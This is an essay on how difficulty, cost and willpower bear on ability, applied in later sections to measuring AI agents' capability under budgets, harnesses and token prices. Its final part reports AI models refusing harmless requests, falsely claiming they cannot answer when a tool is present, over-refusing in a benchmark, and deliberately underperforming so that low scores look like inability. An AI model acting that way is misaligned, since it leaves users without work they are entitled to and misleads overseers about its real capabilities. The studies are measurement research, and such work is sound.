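van Ackeren (2018), in *How Morality Becomes Demanding Cost vs. Difficulty and Restriction*, defends the standard view. He accepts that difficulty can make morality more demanding, but only insofar as it leads to further costs. He says the same about restrictions on people's options, which can stop them from doing what they want for their own well-being, limit the preferences and projects they develop later, and make their society less open. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, also keeps to the tradition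 of measuring demandingness by cost.

Van Ackeren could say that the frightened man's dread is an additional cost, since he would suffer both the dread and the pain, while the cool man would suffer only the pain. This explains many cases, because forcing oneself to do something is usually unpleasant. But the unpleasantness does not always match the difficulty. A parachutist may feel sick with dread and still jump on the signal every time. A woman in a warm bed may not dread the outing she has promised to go on, and may even look forward to it, but still take forty minutes to get up. If psychological difficulty were only unpleasantness, jumping would be harder for the parachutist than getting up is for the woman.

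Van Ackeren could reply that the promise is not too demanding just because the bed is warm. That seems right, but how much morality can demand of someone is a different question from how much power she has. York imagines villagers who take turns keeping watch at night and must blow a horn if attackers come, although the sound will draw the attackers towards whoever blows it. York uses the example to show that someone can have a duty even when fulfilling it has an extreme cost. Suppose one guard blows the horn at once, while another, who faces the same risk, struggles to raise it to her lips. They have the same duty, but the first guard has more power to warn the village. Van Ackeren may therefore be right about moral demands even if psychological difficulty reduces power independently of cost.

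The restrictions van Ackeren discusses don't reduce power in the same way. Someone whose morality forbids her to work on Sundays is still able to do so, though she may feel terrible afterwards.

McElwee also says his argument has significant implications for what we ought to do about severe global poverty. A wealthy woman might hardly miss a thousand pounds and still struggle to give it to people she will never meet. If that struggle makes the duty more demanding, a miser would have even more reason to complain. He finds giving money away harder than she does, but most of us would be reluctant to excuse him for that.

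### People who would succeed but cannot try

Psychological difficulty is also a problem for the simple conditional account of ability, on which someone is able to do whatever she would do if she tried. Suppose a woman with a phobia of spiders finds a slow, harmless one in the bath. She is physically capable of picking it up and would succeed if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try. The account implies that she is able to pick up the spider, even though there seems to be an important sense in which she can't.

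Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, notes that philosophers typically treat such cases as counterexamples to conditional accounts, which have fallen out of favour. He cites Keith Lehrer's classic example of a man whose pathological aversion to red sugar balls stops him from choosing to take one, though he would take one if he chose to.

Adding that the woman must be able to try would explain ability in terms of ability, and it would leave open what makes someone able to try. A better repair is to ask what would happen if she *decided* to pick up the spider. She might kneel by the bath, count to three and not move. She would then fail, although she would have succeeded if she had managed to reach out. The cool man would drink his tea if he decided to. This version counts bringing oneself to act as part of what the agent has to do. It also allows for degrees,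 because with a milder phobia the woman might fail only one time in three.

### What people can't do and what they can't bring themselves to do

Estlund (2011) discusses unwillingness in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* because critics of socialism often say that people are too selfish for it. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. But people often fail to do things they could easily do, so the fact that they *won't* do something does not excuse them. Estlund then considers things people "can't will", meaning that they can't bring themselves to do them even if there is no other obstacle.

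Estlund proposes that a person can do something when she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. His example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road because that is easier than taking it to the dump. Bill wishes he had more willpower, but he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. On Estlund's proposal, Bill can stop, because he would tend to succeed if he kept trying. This fits the judgement that Bill ought to stop. If he were unable to, his selfishness would excuse him, which is absurd.

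Estlund thinks it would make no difference if everyone were as selfish as Bill. We can imagine everyone lining up behind him, giving the same excuse and getting the same answer. Estlund repeated this argument in 2020. He sets aside phobias, addictions and compulsions, and allows that some may excuse people. So he does not claim that the woman with the phobia ought to pick up the spider, or that she is able to.

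Estlund's verdict about Bill is persuasive, but it relies partly on inferring what Bill can do from what he ought to do. Estlund acknowledges in *Reply to Wiens* (2015) that without a conditional account of ability, he would have to rest his case on such judgements about duty and the principle that "ought" implies "can". This reasoning does not suit Cohen's purposes, because he wanted to describe people's powers without relying on moral judgements. If two people have equally weak wills, they should be equally able to take out the rubbish, even if only one of them has a duty to do it.

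Wiens gives the strongest reply to Estlund by questioning what it means to "try and not give up". It can't mean completing every step, because someone who can't do a backflip can't do a dive that includes one, even if she would complete the dive if she managed the backflip. Wiens suggests that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed after repeated good-faith attempts. Danny gives up writing a book after a week because he can't be bothered, so he may still be able to write one. Claudia writes impeccable prose and works for a year before despair and a lack of confidence stop her, and the same thing happens with each new book she starts. Wiens concludes that she is unable to write a book, just as someone who can run a mile may be unable to run a marathon.

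Estlund replies with the example of Tal, a lawyer who gives up his practice to write a book. Tal works hard for months, but eventually he reluctantly stops writing because he wants to be a lawyer. He made a serious effort, and would probably make the same choice again, so Wiens would have to say that he is unable to write a book. Estlund finds this implausible because Tal has simply decided not to write one. He also imagines Janna, who for moral reasons keeps her investments out of apartheid South Africa. She forgoes tens of thousands of dollars before she gives in. If her serious effort meant she was unable to hold out, she would have had no duty to do so.

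These examples suggest that neither proposal draws the line in quite the right place. Estlund treats Claudia like Danny, and Wiens treats her like Tal. But Danny is unwilling to do the work and Tal gives up because writing the book would mean losing his career, whereas Claudia thinks the book is worth writing but can't keep herself going. Her psychological difficulty reduces her power to write a book, even if it doesn't eliminate it. But much depends on how we describe her. Estlund's version of Claudia is more like Tal, since she still has ideas and can still work but gives up because she dreads the book's reception.

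Wiens's other main example is Maggie, who lives under a dictator whose regime would fall if two per cent of the population kept up a protest. Nobody knows this, and protesters risk their families' lives as well as their own. Maggie weighs the risks and decides to tell her husband that she wants to organise a protest, but when she sits down with him, she is too frightened to speak. The same thing later happens with her closest friend, and it keeps happening for years. Wiens insists that Maggie has accepted the possible cost, and that her fear is a further obstacle rather than a decision that the risk is too great.

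Estlund thinks Maggie's fear makes her unable to speak only if it does more than give her a motive to stop trying, for example by making her unable to breathe properly or think straight. He compares this to climbing a very high ladder. Most people climb the lowest rungs without much hesitation. Higher up, they become reluctant and may say they can't bring themselves to go on, though Estlund sees no reason yet to call them unable. Higher still, they may be so frightened that they can no longer function as agents, and more effort would not help.

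The ladder gives us a reason to class psychological difficulty as a form of difficulty. As an action becomes psychologically harder, it gets closer to being impossible, as Cohen's difficult actions do, and not just unbearable. Self-control is then something an action can require of an agent, along with strength and skill.

If psychological difficulty reduces power by degrees, we can say that Bill is less than fully able to take out his rubbish and still not excuse him. If he sincerely resolves to take it out and often fails, he has less power to do so than a neighbour with more self-control, but enough to make his behaviour inexcusable. The same answer helps with Estlund's objection that, on Wiens's proposal, justice could not forbid cruelty if people tended to give in to cruel impulses after earnest efforts to resist them. Such people would find restraint hard, but most would still have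 some power to restrain themselves.

People can also change how difficult they find something. The woman with the phobia might get treatment, and Bill might develop better habits. Other dispositions may be harder to change. In *The Relevance of Human Nature*, Southwood considers the suggestion that we could have done little or nothing to stop being partial towards our own children.

### Talented workers who want higher pay

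The distinction between being unable and being unwilling is central to Cohen's dispute with John Rawls about incentives. Rawls's *difference principle* permits economic inequalities that are necessary to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. For example, higher pay may lead talented people to produce more, which may benefit everyone else. Johannsen, in *Cohen’s Equivocal Attack on Rawls’s Basic Structure Restriction*, explains that Cohen finds "necessary" ambiguous. Higher pay might be necessary because talented people are literally unable to produce more without it, perhaps because they could not get through stressful training without expensive leisure, or only because they would choose to produce less without it.

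Suppose a surgeon performs six operations a week on a salary of £60,000, and would perform ten on £150,000. She might need the extra money for childcare, in which case she currently lacks the means to perform ten. The four extra operations might be costly to her because they would leave her exhausted and miserable. She might want to perform them but, after losing a patient, be unable to bring herself to do so. Or she might be able to perform ten and still have as good a life as anyone else, but hold out for more money because she knows the hospital will pay it.

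Cohen's criticism applies to the surgeon who holds out for higher pay, because she makes that pay necessary by refusing to do the work without it. If she believes in the difference principle, as Rawls expects of citizens in a just society, it is hard to see how she can justify her refusal to the people who would benefit from the operations. The surgeon for whom the work is a burden has a better case. Cohen thinks we should consider people's welfare as well as their income, so extra pay may do no more than compensate her for the burden. He also allows people a "personal prerogative" to pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, so they need not devote their whole lives to the worst off.

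Rawls's defenders reply that the difference principle is meant for a society's institutions, not for personal choices. Cohen answers that Rawls focuses on institutions because they profoundly affect people's lives, and that personal choices together do too. Whoever is right, a government setting salaries has to consider what surgeons will actually do. If every surgeon would hold out for more pay, refusing it would mean fewer operations. Estlund similarly distinguishes proposing an institution from saying what justice requires. An economy that gave everyone the same income after tax, and relied on them to earn as much as they could before tax, would be a worthless proposal if people would not comply. In his view, justice might still require them to set it up *and* comply.

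Even if Cohen is right about the surgeon who holds out, it may be hard to identify her. Johannsen describes Andrew Williams's objection that we can't reliably compare how burdensome different people find their jobs, partly because people often deceive themselves about how satisfied they are. It is also unclear how far the personal prerogative extends. So citizens may be unable to tell whether they are doing enough, and Johannsen adds that some will inadvertently do more than their share and others less. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (late entrant)* (2009) raises a similar problem about office workers. Someone who always complains about working hard may enjoy complaining, while a colleague who finishes an hour's work in five minutes may be mentally exhausted by it. The post calls this problem so difficult that it seems insoluble.

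### Changing the incentive while keeping the task the same

We can't settle the matter just by offering the surgeon more money and seeing whether she performs more operations, because every version of her performs ten on £150,000, including the one who needs childcare. The hospital would learn more by changing one thing at a time. It could give her £90,000 that she keeps however many operations she performs. It could offer the money only for extra operations and pay it at the end of the year, too late to help with this year's childcare. It could make the operations less exhausting without paying her more. Or it could let her commit months in advance to ten operations on her old salary.

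| Why she performs only six operations | Money with no conditions | Pay for extra operations, at the end of the year | Less exhausting operations | Commitment in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can't afford childcare | Performs more | No change, unless she can borrow | No change | Declines |
| The extra work is a heavy burden | No change | Performs more | Performs more | Declines |
| She can't bring herself to do more | No change | May perform more | Probably no change | Accepts |
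| She is holding out for more pay | No change | Performs more | No change | Declines |

These predictions are simplified, and more than one explanation may be true of the same person. Offering a commitment is useful because someone who wants to act but struggles to bring herself to do it has a reason to want help. The frightened man might ask a friend to lift the cup to his lips, if that would spare him the struggle but not the pain. The cool man would decline the same help because he has decided against the tea.

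Psychologists already vary incentives and task demands separately. In *The Effect of Task Demand and Incentive on Neurophysiological and Cardiovascular Markers*, Fairclough and Ewing (2017) changed the load on participants' working memory and the money they could earn, and measured effort through brain activity and cardiovascular responses. They draw on the theory that people put in effort in proportion to a task's demands, as long as success is possible and worthwhile. If that is right, higher pay may lead someone to do more by making a greater effort worthwhile, even if the task was not easy for them before.

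Another method is to find out how much people want to be paid for mental effort. *Domain-general cognitive motivation* describes a study that uses people's decisions to measure the cost of effort in working memory and speech comprehension tasks. In Cohen's terms, this measures cost rather than difficulty, since his cyclist would ask for no payment to make the difficult ride to Heathrow.

Someone who does not respond to any incentive may still be able to act, because she may be refusing on principle. If the woman with the phobia would pick up the spider to save her child's life, she has some power to pick it up, but she may still find it extremely difficult.

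The tests are also less reliable when the person being tested benefits from the result. If the hospital pays more to surgeons who find the work a burden, a surgeon who is holding out has a reason to complain of exhaustion and to perform more operations when the hospital makes them easier. The hospital would do better to run the tests when her future pay does not depend on the results.

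## AI agents under limited resources

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (software trained to produce text) works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Researchers measure an agent's capability by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. They also have to decide how much money, time and computation to allow for each attempt, and how often the agent must succeed to count as capable, because a claim that an agent can do a task is incomplete without both.

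### Budgets and success rates

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested five AI models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsettled in August. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that each model had one attempt at each conjecture and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An attempt ended when the model succeeded, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

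Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Two and five are both correct answers to how many conjectures Astra could settle, but for different budgets.

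Astra disproved conjecture 74 in all six attempts and proved conjecture 126 in all four. We can use these repeated successes to draw up a rough power schedule, with spending in place of sacrifice:

| Amount spent | Conjecture 74 settled | Conjecture 126 settled |
|---|---:|---:|
| $100 | 2 of 6 attempts | 0 of 4 attempts |
| $200 | 4 of 6 attempts | 2 of 4 attempts |
| $300 | 6 of 6 attempts | 4 of 4 attempts |

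With $100, Astra could disprove conjecture 74 if we require success in one attempt out of three, but not if we require four out of five. The table is based on very few attempts, and Astra might have worked differently had it known it had only $100.

The original run gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software metered its spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 still available. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores and so did not count a disproof of conjecture 1 that cost $405. But they acknowledge that Astra paced its work by the wrong figure. It might have finished that disproof for less if the tool had shown the true one. Like Cohen's man who wrongly believes the door is locked, an agent with false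 information about its means may achieve less than it is able to.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs about $10,000 on average, since a $300 attempt succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. But $10,000 won't necessarily buy a solution to a particular conjecture on the list. Conjecture 74 never cost Astra more than $271, whereas all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed.

Those failures do not show that the conjectures were out of reach for everyone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), updated on 29 October, lists 17 of the 68 as solved, so at least 12 that Astra never settled in Epoch AI's attempts have since been solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI had observed in September that AI companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results. We cannot learn from a list of successes how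 much a company spent or how often it failed.

Some computer scientists now include both the budget and the success threshold in their definitions. They count cost in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026), a task belongs to a certain class if some strategy can solve it within *n* tokens at quality θ. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) defines a similar quantity for strategies that all use the same model:

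> κ(θ) = the least token cost at which any strategy achieves an expected quality of at least θ

Like Hendrickx's account of difficulty, this definition is based on the least demanding method. But experimenters can observe only the methods they try, so a successful experiment gives only an upper bound on a task's cost, and a failed one leaves open whether a better method would have worked.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

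METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. It gives agents tasks of different lengths, mainly in software, and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. An agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the task's difficulty, not the agent's working time. Astra's 15 hours of work on conjecture 74 in the original run therefore do not give it a time horizon of 15 hours.

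The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4 hours and 50 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon on the same original set of tasks was reportedly 27 minutes.

METR has since enlarged the set, and METR (2026) describes correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives newer figures, which it read from METR's data file in October 2026:

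| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4.9 hours | about 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes |

The later model's horizon is about two and a half times as long at 50 per cent, but less than one and a half times as long at 80 per cent. The uncertainty is large, since the 95 per cent interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The 50 per cent horizon may matter more to someone who can check the agent's work and discard the failures; otherwise, the 80 per cent horizon will matter more.

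Human time is a reasonable proxy for difficulty in one respect, because it measures a task's total demand, including that of a long series of easy steps, whether or not the AI agent succeeds. But it measures the demand on a human, which can differ from the demand on a machine. A clerk needs a long time to stamp ten thousand envelopes because each stamp takes a moment. A short logical puzzle may take the same clerk only five minutes, yet defeat a machine that could stamp envelopes all day. METR mentions letting a task's difficulty for language models differ from its human time as a possible refinement, but has not yet explored it thoroughly.

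The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR's newer set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. Open problems may have no human time at all. For example, Erdős posed conjecture 1 in 1931, and nobody knows how long a skilled mathematician would have needed to disprove it.

Even when researchers time people, they may measure motivation as well as difficulty. A programmer who takes six hours might find the task hard or see no reason to hurry. Motivation also affects comparisons with human reliability, such as the one in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which looks for the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. A discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers the possibility that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest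 tasks, which would make Claude Opus 4.5's horizon only 35.9 minutes.

### The means supplied

People finish each puzzle game in the ARC-AGI-3 test in about ten minutes without being told the rules. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. Some of the model's difficulty came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves.

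ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000.

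The Provider Adapter gave Astra more power to complete the games, much as a helicopter would give Cohen more power to get his friend to the airport. Researchers who want to compare models should still give them the same harness, as ARC Prize does with the Standard one. But someone who wants to know what Astra can do for its users should test it with the tools they would have.

More reasoning at each step does not always raise the total cost. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent for about $50,000 with reasoning turned off, and 62.7 per cent for about half as much at the maximum setting, presumably because it wasted fewer moves. More reasoning did not always improve the score either, since Astra scored only 17.5 per cent at the lowest setting above zero. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent without any reasoning, so the better harness made more difference than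 the reasoning setting.

Other developers have reported large effects from similar changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes an earlier improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol to retaining its reasoning and compressing its conversations. The harness vendor Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent.

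Extra tools do not always help. In the Erdős tests, Epoch AI gave the agents an offline library of 476,000 papers and let them delegate work to subagents, although neither had improved accuracy on an earlier set of conjectures. Baldwin's point about power resources applies here too, because we can't tell whether a library is useful without knowing the task.

Users can also help an agent succeed by explaining clearly what they want. In one coding task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent given the original problem report succeeded 47 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 99 per cent at high effort. Across ten descriptions of the same task that were more structured, the overall success rate was 99.6 per cent.

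Hu and Potetz's group at Google proposed a more systematic way to vary what an agent receives. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, study models that process images and video as well as text. They divide each task into smaller ones, some of which depend on others. To put photographs of a scene in order, for example, a model may first have to work out where the camera was. They then define capability by what happens to these prerequisites:

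> Cap(X; a) = the probability that the model solves task X when all its prerequisites are in state a

A model's *natural capability* is its success rate without help. Its *intrinsic capability* is its success rate when researchers give it correct answers to the prerequisite steps, and its *resilience capability* is its success rate when they give it wrong ones. If a model does badly without help but well with correct answers, it is probably failing at an earlier step. If it does badly even with correct answers, the final step itself is difficult for it.

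Hu and colleagues tested 12 models. On tasks classed as cognitive, the models' average capability rose from 0.41 (natural) to 0.72 (intrinsic) when they had the right prerequisites, which eliminated more than half the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, nearly three-quarters of the errors remained. The most useful prerequisite was rarely the one that models found hardest. In one example, having the correct answer to one prerequisite raised success on the final task from 0.27 to 0.65, although models did worse on a different prerequisite.

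Natural capability is closest to Cohen's notion of power, because it concerns what the model can do with the means it has. Intrinsic capability is more like the general ability of a tennis player who has no racquet but could serve if someone handed her one. Resilience capability resembles Barry's question of how much opposition an actor can overcome. However, one form of opposition, wrong answers, improved the performance of 10 of the 12 models on cognitive tasks, perhaps because even a wrong answer indicates what kind of information the task requires.

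All three measures still need a budget, because a model that fails to locate the camera in one minute might locate it in ten and then no longer need the researchers to supply the answer. The measures show which step causes trouble under given conditions, but not how much effort would overcome it.

Success rates also can't distinguish between models when every model succeeds. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used an AI judge to compare records of models' correct solutions to easier problems, then used the comparisons to predict performance on harder ones. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from a baseline that used only the scores. The method was less reliable when a new kind of model appeared, but the results support the idea that equally successful agents can find the same task unequally difficult.

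### The price of a fixed level of performance

What an agent can do for $300 depends on current prices. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues combined past token prices with records of how many tokens models used on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. They compared models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. The software engineering result is less certain because it rests on only 21 observations.

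Over the same period, the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Both findings can hold because last year's level of performance can get cheaper while this year's best gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science test GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test fixed.

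Redwood Research found less of a slowdown when it added a spending limit to METR's measure. It estimated the longest tasks that models are more likely than not to complete for a set fraction of the human cost, ranging from 1/4 to 1/32. The length of these tasks grew about as fast as it did without the limit. But this limit allows more money for longer tasks, whereas Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the same test fixed. An agent could therefore keep getting better at work that people would pay a lot for while improving more slowly on a fixed budget.

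Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much smaller fall in prices. In the revised version of November 2026, the price per token at a fixed level of quality fell by about 40 per cent a year, a factor of about 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026, but it did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu found no clear rise or fall in the price of a completed task and withdrew an earlier result on this from August. The data contained only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply it to all the earlier months.

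Part of the disagreement arises because Zhu tracks list prices across the market, while Gundlach and colleagues track the models with the best combination of price and performance. Price per token also does not reflect changes in the number of tokens a task requires. In an example from Epoch AI, scoring about 27 per cent on a mathematics test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

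Gundlach and colleagues ask the more relevant question for judging what a user has the power to do, because a user can choose the cheapest model that is good enough. But their data end in November 2025, and Zhu's results are a reason not to assume that prices kept falling as quickly after that.

Zhu also found that six of the benchmarks behind the quality scale showed signs that models might have seen the answers in training. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of the three statistical treatments the estimated fall in price became much slower. This problem recalls the inverse rule because, as with Goldman's measure of power, people can agree on a ranking but disagree about the size of the differences.

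### Whose cost and whose power

In Cohen's terms, the computation an agent uses is a demand on its means, so it is part of the task's difficulty. It is a cost only if someone sacrifices something by spending it, as the user who pays the bill does. The $218 that Astra used to disprove conjecture 74 in the original run might be trivial for a company but a month's savings for a student. The task would be equally difficult for both users, but its cost to the student would be much greater.

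Money is therefore an imperfect measure of an agent's effort. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* allows the cost of a token to stand for either a price or the underlying computation, and uses "price" and "cost" interchangeably. But conjecture 1 shows that the price can change while the computation stays the same. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, exactly the same computation would have produced Astra's $405 disproof for less than $300, and Astra's score would have been three out of 68 instead of two.

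The developer pays for the hardware and electricity, and recovers some or all of the cost from users. It also paid for the model's training. Under Harsanyi's distinction, training is a cost of acquiring a power rather than using it, as are the years a teacher spends qualifying.

It is harder to say whether the agent itself bears a cost. If an agent has $300 for five tasks and spends it all on the first, it cannot do the other four. But the agent bears a cost only if this makes it worse off, and we can't determine from test scores whether an AI system can be worse off. If it can't, the cost falls on the user who wanted the other tasks done, and the agent is like Cohen's cyclist, who works hard but gives nothing up.

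The same distinction arises when ARC Prize compares Astra's costs with those of human players. It paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It says that most of this fee was for their time and willingness, and that the energy their brains used would cost about 0.067 cents a game at electricity prices. The fee compensates people for what they give up to play, while the energy is part of what playing requires. ARC Prize considers the energy a closer comparison with AI. But the price of running Astra may also cover hardware and profit, so the human fee is the better comparison for someone who only wants to know the cost of getting a game played.

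A similar question is whose power an agent's success represents. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks whether people can be subject to the power of a computing system, or only to the power of those who run it. He answers that if designers or deployers effectively control the system, the power is theirs. But if the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it operates at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, perhaps the system itself exercises power. He does not think this requires it to be conscious or a moral agent.

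Lazar is mainly concerned with power over people, and his test is less decisive for the power to do things. A closely supervised clerk has the power to write a report, and her employer has the power to get it written. Similarly, Astra can have the power to disprove a conjecture even if a user decides when it tries. The user has the power to get it disproved, just as Cohen's traveller has the power to travel because his gang will protect him.

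Astra's power to settle conjectures depends on how many tokens it may use and what tools it has, while the user's power to get them settled also depends on the price and how much money she has. OpenAI can change the price, the tools and the amount of computation available. If it doubled the price, a user with $300 would have less power to get conjectures settled, but Astra would have as much power as before with the same number of tokens.

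## Refusal and inability in AI agents

An agent may have all the money, time and tools it needs for a task and still not do it. Suppose a user asks an agent why a program keeps crashing and gets no useful answer. The agent may have tried and failed. It may have declined because its training or instructions led it to treat the request as a possible attack. A safeguard, such as separate software that screens requests, may have stopped the work. Or the agent may have wrongly said that it couldn't examine programs.

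Users often can't tell from the reply alone which of these happened. "I can't help with that" fits nearly all of them, because "can't" may mean either "unable to" or "not allowed to". A safeguard may also pass the request to a weaker model, whose poor answer looks like an ordinary failure. A full record of the run shows whether the agent tried the task and whether other software intervened. A tester usually has to change one condition and compare the results to find out whether the agent could have done the task.

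| Why the task goes undone | What the record shows | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails | An attempt with a wrong or unfinished result | More time or better tools may help, but permission makes no difference |
| The agent declines | A refusal and no serious attempt | The same agent does equally hard work on a permitted subject |
| A safeguard blocks the task | An intervention by other software | The same model does the task for users whom the developer exempts |
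| The agent wrongly claims to be unable | A reply that it can't do the task | The same agent does the same task when something irrelevant changes |

Declining and blocking are both forms of refusal, and neither shows that the system could have done the task. People are unwilling only if they would have had a real chance of success, but a model may decline a chemistry question that it would have got wrong. Its performance on a permitted subject is weak evidence of its ability in a refused one, since a model can be good at one subject and bad at another. A capable model may also underperform deliberately because someone has instructed or trained it to, and its low score then looks like inability.

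### False claims of inability

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Joel Wester and colleagues separated refusals due to inability from refusals due to policy in 2024, but accepted whatever reason the model gave. Other researchers had studied over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, often because it superficially resembles a dangerous one. One group reduced over-refusal by further training without making the models less safe, which suggests that the models could already answer these requests before the training.

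Paturi and colleagues looked for claims of inability that they could show to be false. They wrote 500 pairs of questions across ten subjects, with one tool for each subject. Only one question in each pair needed the tool. The geography tool, for example, looked up facts about places. It was meant for finding the current population of Nagpur, but not for naming the capital of Australia.

Six models answered the questions that needed no tool. Each model did so under three conditions: with no tool, with the subject's tool available, and with the tool available after the model had used it earlier in the same conversation. The models also answered the questions that did need the tool, to check that they could use it. Nobody told them to use or avoid it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each final answer was correct.

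With no tool, the six models answered 98.2 per cent of the questions correctly. With an unnecessary tool available, they answered 63.5 per cent correctly. The average hides large differences:

| Model | Correct with no tool | Correct with an unnecessary tool | Used the unnecessary tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
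| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

The clearest false claims of inability came from Flash-Lite. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. With a tool available, it failed to answer correctly 383 times out of 500 but used the tool only 39 times, so at least 344 of those failures happened without tool use.

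Llama's results are harder to interpret. It used the tool in about three-quarters of its attempts, so many of its failures may have come from using the wrong method rather than from claiming to be unable. Paturi and colleagues counted correct answers, not false claims of inability, so we cannot tell from the fall from 98.2 to 63.5 per cent how common such claims were.

Many of the lost answers were recovered by adding a short instruction that tools were optional and did not limit the questions a model could answer. Flash-Lite's score with an unnecessary tool rose from 23.4 to 64.4 per cent, and Llama's from 38.0 to 83.6 per cent. The instruction gave the models no new facts about geography or weather, so the improvement is good evidence that they had already been capable of giving the recovered answers. However, with the instruction, GPT-OSS used the tool in 72.4 per cent of the cases where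 it needed it, down from 94.4 per cent, and answered fewer of those questions correctly.

The models lost 1,056 correct answers when the tool became available. When they had used the tool earlier in the conversation, they recovered 410 of these but lost 232 others. A model's overall score could therefore stay about the same while its answers to many individual questions changed.

The study is limited because each model answered each question only once per condition, and the judge belonged to the same family as three of the models. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. But a few misjudged answers could hardly explain a drop of 76 percentage points, and two models showed almost no drop, so the problem is avoidable.

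### When refusing is the right answer

Sometimes a model is right to say that it can't answer. If a document gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, and nothing else indicates which figure is correct, the model should point out the contradiction instead of choosing one. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) divides this skill into detecting that the text does not support an answer and identifying why.

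The test items began as two sets of 100 questions that leading models had answered correctly. Four of the models being tested then altered the questions or the accompanying texts, for example by removing a necessary fact, introducing a contradiction or adding a false assumption. Some changes were slight enough that a competent model should still answer. This produced 1,600 items with a single document and 1,506 with several documents. A model could either answer or refuse by choosing a code for its reason, and a refusal counted as correct only if the reason was right.

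None of the more than 30 models was good at refusing correctly when it should have refused. Claude 4 Sonnet did best with a single document, refusing correctly in 73.0 per cent of these cases, but its rate fell to 36.1 per cent with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best with several documents, at 47.4 per cent.

GPT-4o detected most of the flaws but refused far too often. With single documents, it missed only 4.3 per cent of the refusals it should have made but refused over 60 per cent of the questions it should have answered. When a refusal was appropriate, it gave the right reason only 54.1 per cent of the time. Judging a model's refusals requires both error rates, because a model that refused everything would never miss a refusal. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to wrongly refuse more questions.

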